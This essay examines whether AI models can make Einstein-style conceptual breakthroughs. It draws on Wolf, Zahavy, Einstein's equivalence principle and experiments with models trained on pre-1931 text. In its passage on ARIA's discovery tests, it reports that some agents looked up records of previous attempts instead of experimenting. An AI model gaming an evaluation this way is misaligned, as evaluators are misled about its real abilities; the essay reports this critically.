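Researchers can test an idea in a laboratory only after somebody has the concepts to state it. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with concepts that mathematicians mostly already had, and the research proposals that impressed reviewers in 2024 were for new ways of doing familiar tasks. After the results of 2026, the strongest remaining doubt is whether models can do what Boden calls transforming. On this view, a model may find almost anything within an existing framework but will not replace it.

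### Obedient students

Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025) gave an early version of this argument. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had been a straight-A student who could guess what examiners would ask, and he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He suspects that being good at school was part of the problem, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are building models that resemble this kind of student. The models do "manifold filling", his term for filling the gaps between things people already know. A breakthrough, he argues, requires someone to ask whether everyone is wrong, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun.

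Wolf's claim that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is out of date, because the zeta bound is a counterexample. But he also expected models to find elegant proofs soon and said these would not count. He would be impressed by a machine that invented a better game than Go, not by one that found a brilliant move in it.

Wolf's own examples are less clear than he suggests. Aristarchus of Samos had put the Sun at the centre about 1,800 years before Copernicus, so the idea was already in the "training data". The hard part was taking it seriously when nearly every authority rejected it. Wolf also cites CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned into a tool for editing genes. Their work was enormously important, but it gave a known mechanism a new use, which is closer to combining than to transforming.

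Wolf's argument about obedience is stronger. Companies tune models to give answers that people like, and an assistant that kept telling users their textbooks were wrong would usually be mistaken. But because this tendency comes from training, developers can change it, and users can sometimes override it, as Jarred Sumner seems to have done by encouraging Claude.

### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the stronger claim in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models lack a mechanism that discovery requires, no matter how developers tune them.

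He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In it, discovery begins with sense experience. From there the scientist jumps to axioms, the unproved assumptions of a theory, which logic can't supply. The scientist then uses logic to derive particular predictions from the axioms, and these can be compared with experience.

To find out what kind of reasoning could make the jump, Zahavy uses a scheme from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. It distinguishes three kinds of inference, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans:

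- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
- *Induction* infers a rule from cases and results. Every handful from this bag has been white, so all the beans in it are probably white.
- *Abduction* infers a case that would explain a result. All the beans in this bag are white, and the beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from this bag.

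Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain something surprising as abduction. He thinks models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. He accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, his 1915 theory of gravity.

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy grants that language models can also do ordinary abduction, picking the most likely of several known explanations much as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can do *manipulative abduction*, in which a person plays with a mental simulation and arrives at an explanation that has no template in language yet.

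His main example is a thought that Einstein had in 1907 and later called the happiest of his life: someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. Einstein also imagined a physicist in a closed lift in deep space, accelerating steadily upwards. If the physicist lets go of an object at height $h_0$, the floor rushes up to meet it, and its height above the floor after a time $t$ is

$$h=h_0-\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

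where $a$ is the lift's acceleration. The object's mass makes no difference. In a lift standing on the Earth, the formula is the same with the acceleration of gravity, $g$, in place of $a$. But here the mass drops out for a different reason. In Newton's theory, a body's gravitational mass $m_g$ determines how hard gravity pulls it, and its inertial mass $m_i$ determines how much it resists acceleration:

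$$m_i\,a=m_g\,g$$

All bodies fall at the same rate only if each body's inertial and gravitational masses are equal. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory doesn't explain it.

Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, so no experiment inside a small lift can distinguish them. This *equivalence principle* applies to more than falling objects. Light crossing a lift accelerating upward reaches the far wall slightly lower than it would if the lift were at rest, so gravity should bend light too.

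### Was there no error to learn from?

Zahavy's other main argument is that a neural network learns by reducing its errors, and Newton's theory made hardly any. The one known anomaly was a tiny unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy expects that a system trained to reduce errors would also have added a planet rather than rethink space and time. The bending of starlight near the Sun, the best-known confirmation of general relativity, was observed only after Einstein had finished the theory.

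This is a good argument about a system like the orbit model that Vafa and colleagues trained, whose only job was to predict positions. It is weaker for a language model that can read two theories and check whether they agree. By the end of 1905 there was a disagreement to find. The force in Newton's law of gravitation depends on how far apart two bodies are *now*, and in special relativity observers moving at different speeds disagree about what "now" means. If two events are simultaneous for one observer and a distance $x$ apart, an observer who travels along the line between them at speed $v$ finds that they are separated by a time

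$$\Delta t'=\frac{v\,x/c^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For events at the Sun and at the Earth, and an observer travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the difference is about 50 seconds. Newton's law doesn't specify whose "now" to use, so it can't be right as it stands. A careful reader could have worked this out from published papers without any new measurement.

Zahavy concedes much of this. He compares such a contradiction to a bug in computer code and thinks an AI could plausibly flag it, but he replies that finding a bug is different from fixing it. The history supports him. Physicists could tell from the contradiction that something had to change, but there were several ways to change it. In 1912 and 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed theories of gravity that fitted special relativity, but they predicted the wrong shift in Mercury's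 orbit and no bending of starlight.

The data mattered more than Zahavy's argument implies. By his own account, Einstein's 1913 draft theory also failed to explain Mercury's orbit, which was part of the mounting evidence against it in 1915. Much of the work between those years was also of a kind that AI now does well. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations in 1913, but rejected them because they mistakenly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. It took two years to find the mistake. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle catch such an error.

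The remaining step is to choose assumptions, and here scientists have often relied on convictions that the evidence did not require. Einstein was convinced that the laws of physics should not favour any particular way of moving. The Ruffian, a newsletter, gives another example: Michael Faraday, whose Christian belief in an orderly creation led him to expect unity among apparently separate forces. Zahavy suggests that machines may need strong beliefs of this kind. A user could easily give each of a thousand copies of a model a different conviction and have it work out the consequences, but someone would still have to recognise which conviction was worth pursuing.

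A better framework can be hard to recognize because it may predict the same results as a repair to the old one. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide the motion. Einstein's special relativity predicted the same result without an ether.

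*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a language model can tell the two kinds of theory apart. An open model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two rival theories was the reinterpretation, in three historical cases and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time when the theories had their real names. When the researchers replaced every name but kept the figures for how well each theory fitted the data, accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. Accuracy stayed at 100% only for Einstein against Lorentz, because relativity is recognizable from its formula even with the symbols renamed.

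So this model had mostly recognised famous episodes. But it is a small model, and physicists might also struggle with a theory if every term in it were replaced with a meaningless one. Testing the strongest models alongside human experts would be much more informative.

### Does the jump require a body?

Zahavy thinks Einstein could identify acceleration with gravity because he could imagine what both feel like, whereas a language model processes words about falling but has no experience of it. He proposes to remedy this with a world model, meaning a network that simulates an environment, not just an internal structure that mirrors one. Some of these networks only generate video, and an apple falls in their videos because apples usually fall in the training videos. Others, such as DeepMind's Genie, let an agent act inside the simulation. Zahavy hopes agents will one day cut the cable of a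 simulated lift and learn from what happens.

Such simulators may well be useful, but the argument that they are necessary has several problems. The lift experiment takes only a few sentences to describe, and a reader who has never been in a lift can follow it. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but that is evidence about how one person reached an idea and doesn't rule out reaching it another way. Having a body is also not enough to produce the idea, since everyone who has jumped off a wall has had the relevant experience.

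Bodily experience can also mislead. Nobody has travelled at nearly the speed of light, and special relativity is hard to accept because it contradicts people's sense of time. A simulator trained on everyday video would have the same bias. It could show that objects fall the same way in an accelerating lift as in one at rest on the Earth, which requires only Newton's physics, but not that gravity bends light, because no everyday video shows this.

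A language model can also experiment without a body by writing code or controlling a simulator through commands. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, has built tests in which agents must discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of experimenting, so evaluators need to check how an agent reached its answer before calling it a discovery.

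Zahavy restricts his remedy to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics the "experience" might be of abstract structures. Models may already have taken small steps of this kind in mathematics. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on a *Nature* article, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers AI's disproof of Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture in May 2026 a real conceptual advance. He thinks the AI mostly brought together ideas already in the literature but also introduced new abstractions on a small scale. Mullainathan was one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, so he is unlikely to overrate models. If he is right, inventing concepts is a matter of degree, and models have begun to do it.

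### Concepts that grow out of errors

Zahavy says models need an error to learn from, and Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, turns a similar idea into mathematics. The proposal, from December 2025, treats each experience as a list of numbers and each concept as a direction in which experiences can vary. The part of an experience $u$ that a set of concepts $\mathcal{C}$ can't express is the *residual*, $u-\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}u$, where $\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}u$ is the closest description that the concepts allow. With the simplest measure of error, the system tries to minimise

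$$L(\mathcal{C})=\sum_{u}\lVert u-\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}u\rVert^2+\lambda\dim(\mathcal{C})$$

The first term adds up the squared residuals. The second charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every independent concept.

Suppose a system describes fruit by size alone, though fruit also varies in sweetness and smell. The system minimizes a total, which is its squared error plus a penalty of 10 for each concept it uses. A fruit with the values (1, 2, 0) for size, sweetness and smell leaves a residual of (0, 2, 0), because the system can't express sweetness. The squared error is 4, so the total is 14. A concept of sweetness would remove the error but raise the total to 20, so the system doesn't add it. After three such fruits, the total is 22 without the concept and 20 with it, so the system adds it. A concept of smell would raise the total by 10 without reducing the error, because none of these fruits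 has any smell.

By the theorem, any system that follows the rule can extend its concepts only in directions that its residuals support, and if its concepts already explain everything, it will never add another. Imagined experiences count too, but they can help only by revealing an error in a new direction, as a fruit with a strong smell could, or by adding to an existing error.

In Einstein's case, whether there was reason to introduce a new concept depends on what counts as experience. There was almost no residual if only the positions of planets count, but a large one if the system also had to account for the statements of Newton's theory and special relativity together. Amornbunchornvej acknowledges that the residual can change with how experience is encoded, and that the theory doesn't determine which encoding is right.

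The proposal has limits as an account of scientific revolutions. Its new set of concepts always contains the old one, so it can describe adding a concept but not abandoning one, as Einstein abandoned absolute time. It also gives imagined experiences the same weight as real ones, so a system that had encountered one sweet fruit could imagine two more like it and adopt the concept with no further evidence.

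The theorem also doesn't show that language models are confined in this way. Amornbunchornvej presents it as a standard for rational learning and says it isn't a claim about how models are trained. The theorem does suggest that a system searching for new concepts should collect the cases it can't explain and look for what they have in common. A hundred failures in the same direction may justify a new concept, since they are less likely to be noise than a single failure is.

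### Models that stop in the past

The most direct test of these arguments is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. Wolf suggested something similar in 2025, using a recent discovery that should not be in the model's training data. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a cutoff of 1911, with general relativity as the discovery to be made. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with all the mental abilities of people. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposed the same kind of test for transformative discoveries in general.

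To test Zahavy's claim, the training cutoff should fall between special relativity in 1905 and the 1907 review article in which Einstein published the equivalence principle. With a cutoff of 1911, the training data could include that principle, which is the jump Zahavy thinks models can't make. The model would still have to find the equations, but Zahavy thinks AI could plausibly do that.

Using an ordinary model would be much easier, but its training data already contains the answer. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can verify that a model's findings are new if its training data is secret and impossible to search. Telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't work well either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) asked modern models to write like people of an earlier time, and depending on the model, up to 20% of the results revealed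 later knowledge, for example by remarking that something "is not yet known" in 1914. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual terminology. But changing the words may not be enough, because a model can still recognise a discovery from its formula, as one did with relativity.

Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. 张 reports that Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly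 failed, producing plausible imitations of old physics writing.

The remark about light is easy to overrate. Newton had described light as a stream of particles in 1704, so the old texts already contained something like it, and it stands out among the failures because people now know about photons. The failures are also weak evidence about the jump. Hla had supplied the thought experiment and the model still couldn't draw the consequences, so it lacked skills that Zahavy readily accepts modern models have.

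In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They would like to test such models on later inventions, including the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they report no such rediscovery. They also tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could write Python programs after being shown a few examples. With 100 tries per problem, it solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter forwards, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it is very far from inventing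 a new framework.

Later knowledge also leaks in. Old books can have modern introductions, and some documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The modern software that read the scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts. The researchers also used Claude to score talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, which inevitably brought in some modern influence. Even one leaked paragraph about curved spacetime would ruin Hassabis's test, though a few facts about the 1940s hardly matter to someone who only wants to chat with the model.

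It is difficult to show that no text from after the cutoff has leaked into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, later text has leaked in. The paper also measures how surprising descriptions of the events are to the model, since surprise should rise after the cutoff. But a rise in surprise does not prove that the cutoff is clean. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese whose training data stops at 1840, found that surprise at later events also rose in other models of old Chinese texts, including one whose training collection contained the work used in the test.

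Even a perfectly clean model would have too little to learn from. Much old text exists only as scans full of errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But the original ChatGPT could not do physics research, even though it was trained on modern web text. Moving the cutoff back from 1930 to 1906 would shrink the collection. Developers could partly compensate by training the model on mathematical problems that a program can generate and check, as long as the problems used only the mathematics of the time.

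For now, a failure is stronger evidence that the collection is too small than that language models can't make such a discovery. Failure also wouldn't put a model below human level, since thousands of physicists could read the same papers as Einstein and almost none of them came close to general relativity, though the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem in 1915.

If a model produced 100,000 theories and a researcher picked the one that looked like Einstein's, much of the credit would belong to the researcher, who already knew the answer. A fair test would make the model choose its best theory and propose measurements that could prove that theory wrong. Testing models on many discoveries of varying difficulty would also help, because a single target as difficult as general relativity can't show whether models are getting closer.

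Physicists won't have hindsight to judge the frameworks they want next. Models are already very good at working within existing ones. Чанг (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 49 out of 50 on unpublished physics problems that each take experts about a day. The article also reports that experts who disagreed with Astra's answers repeatedly found small mistakes in their own. But Marcela Carena, director of Canada's Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, points out in the same article that a theory can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the world. If a model proposed a replacement for general relativity, physicists might need years of measurements to find out whether the theory was right.
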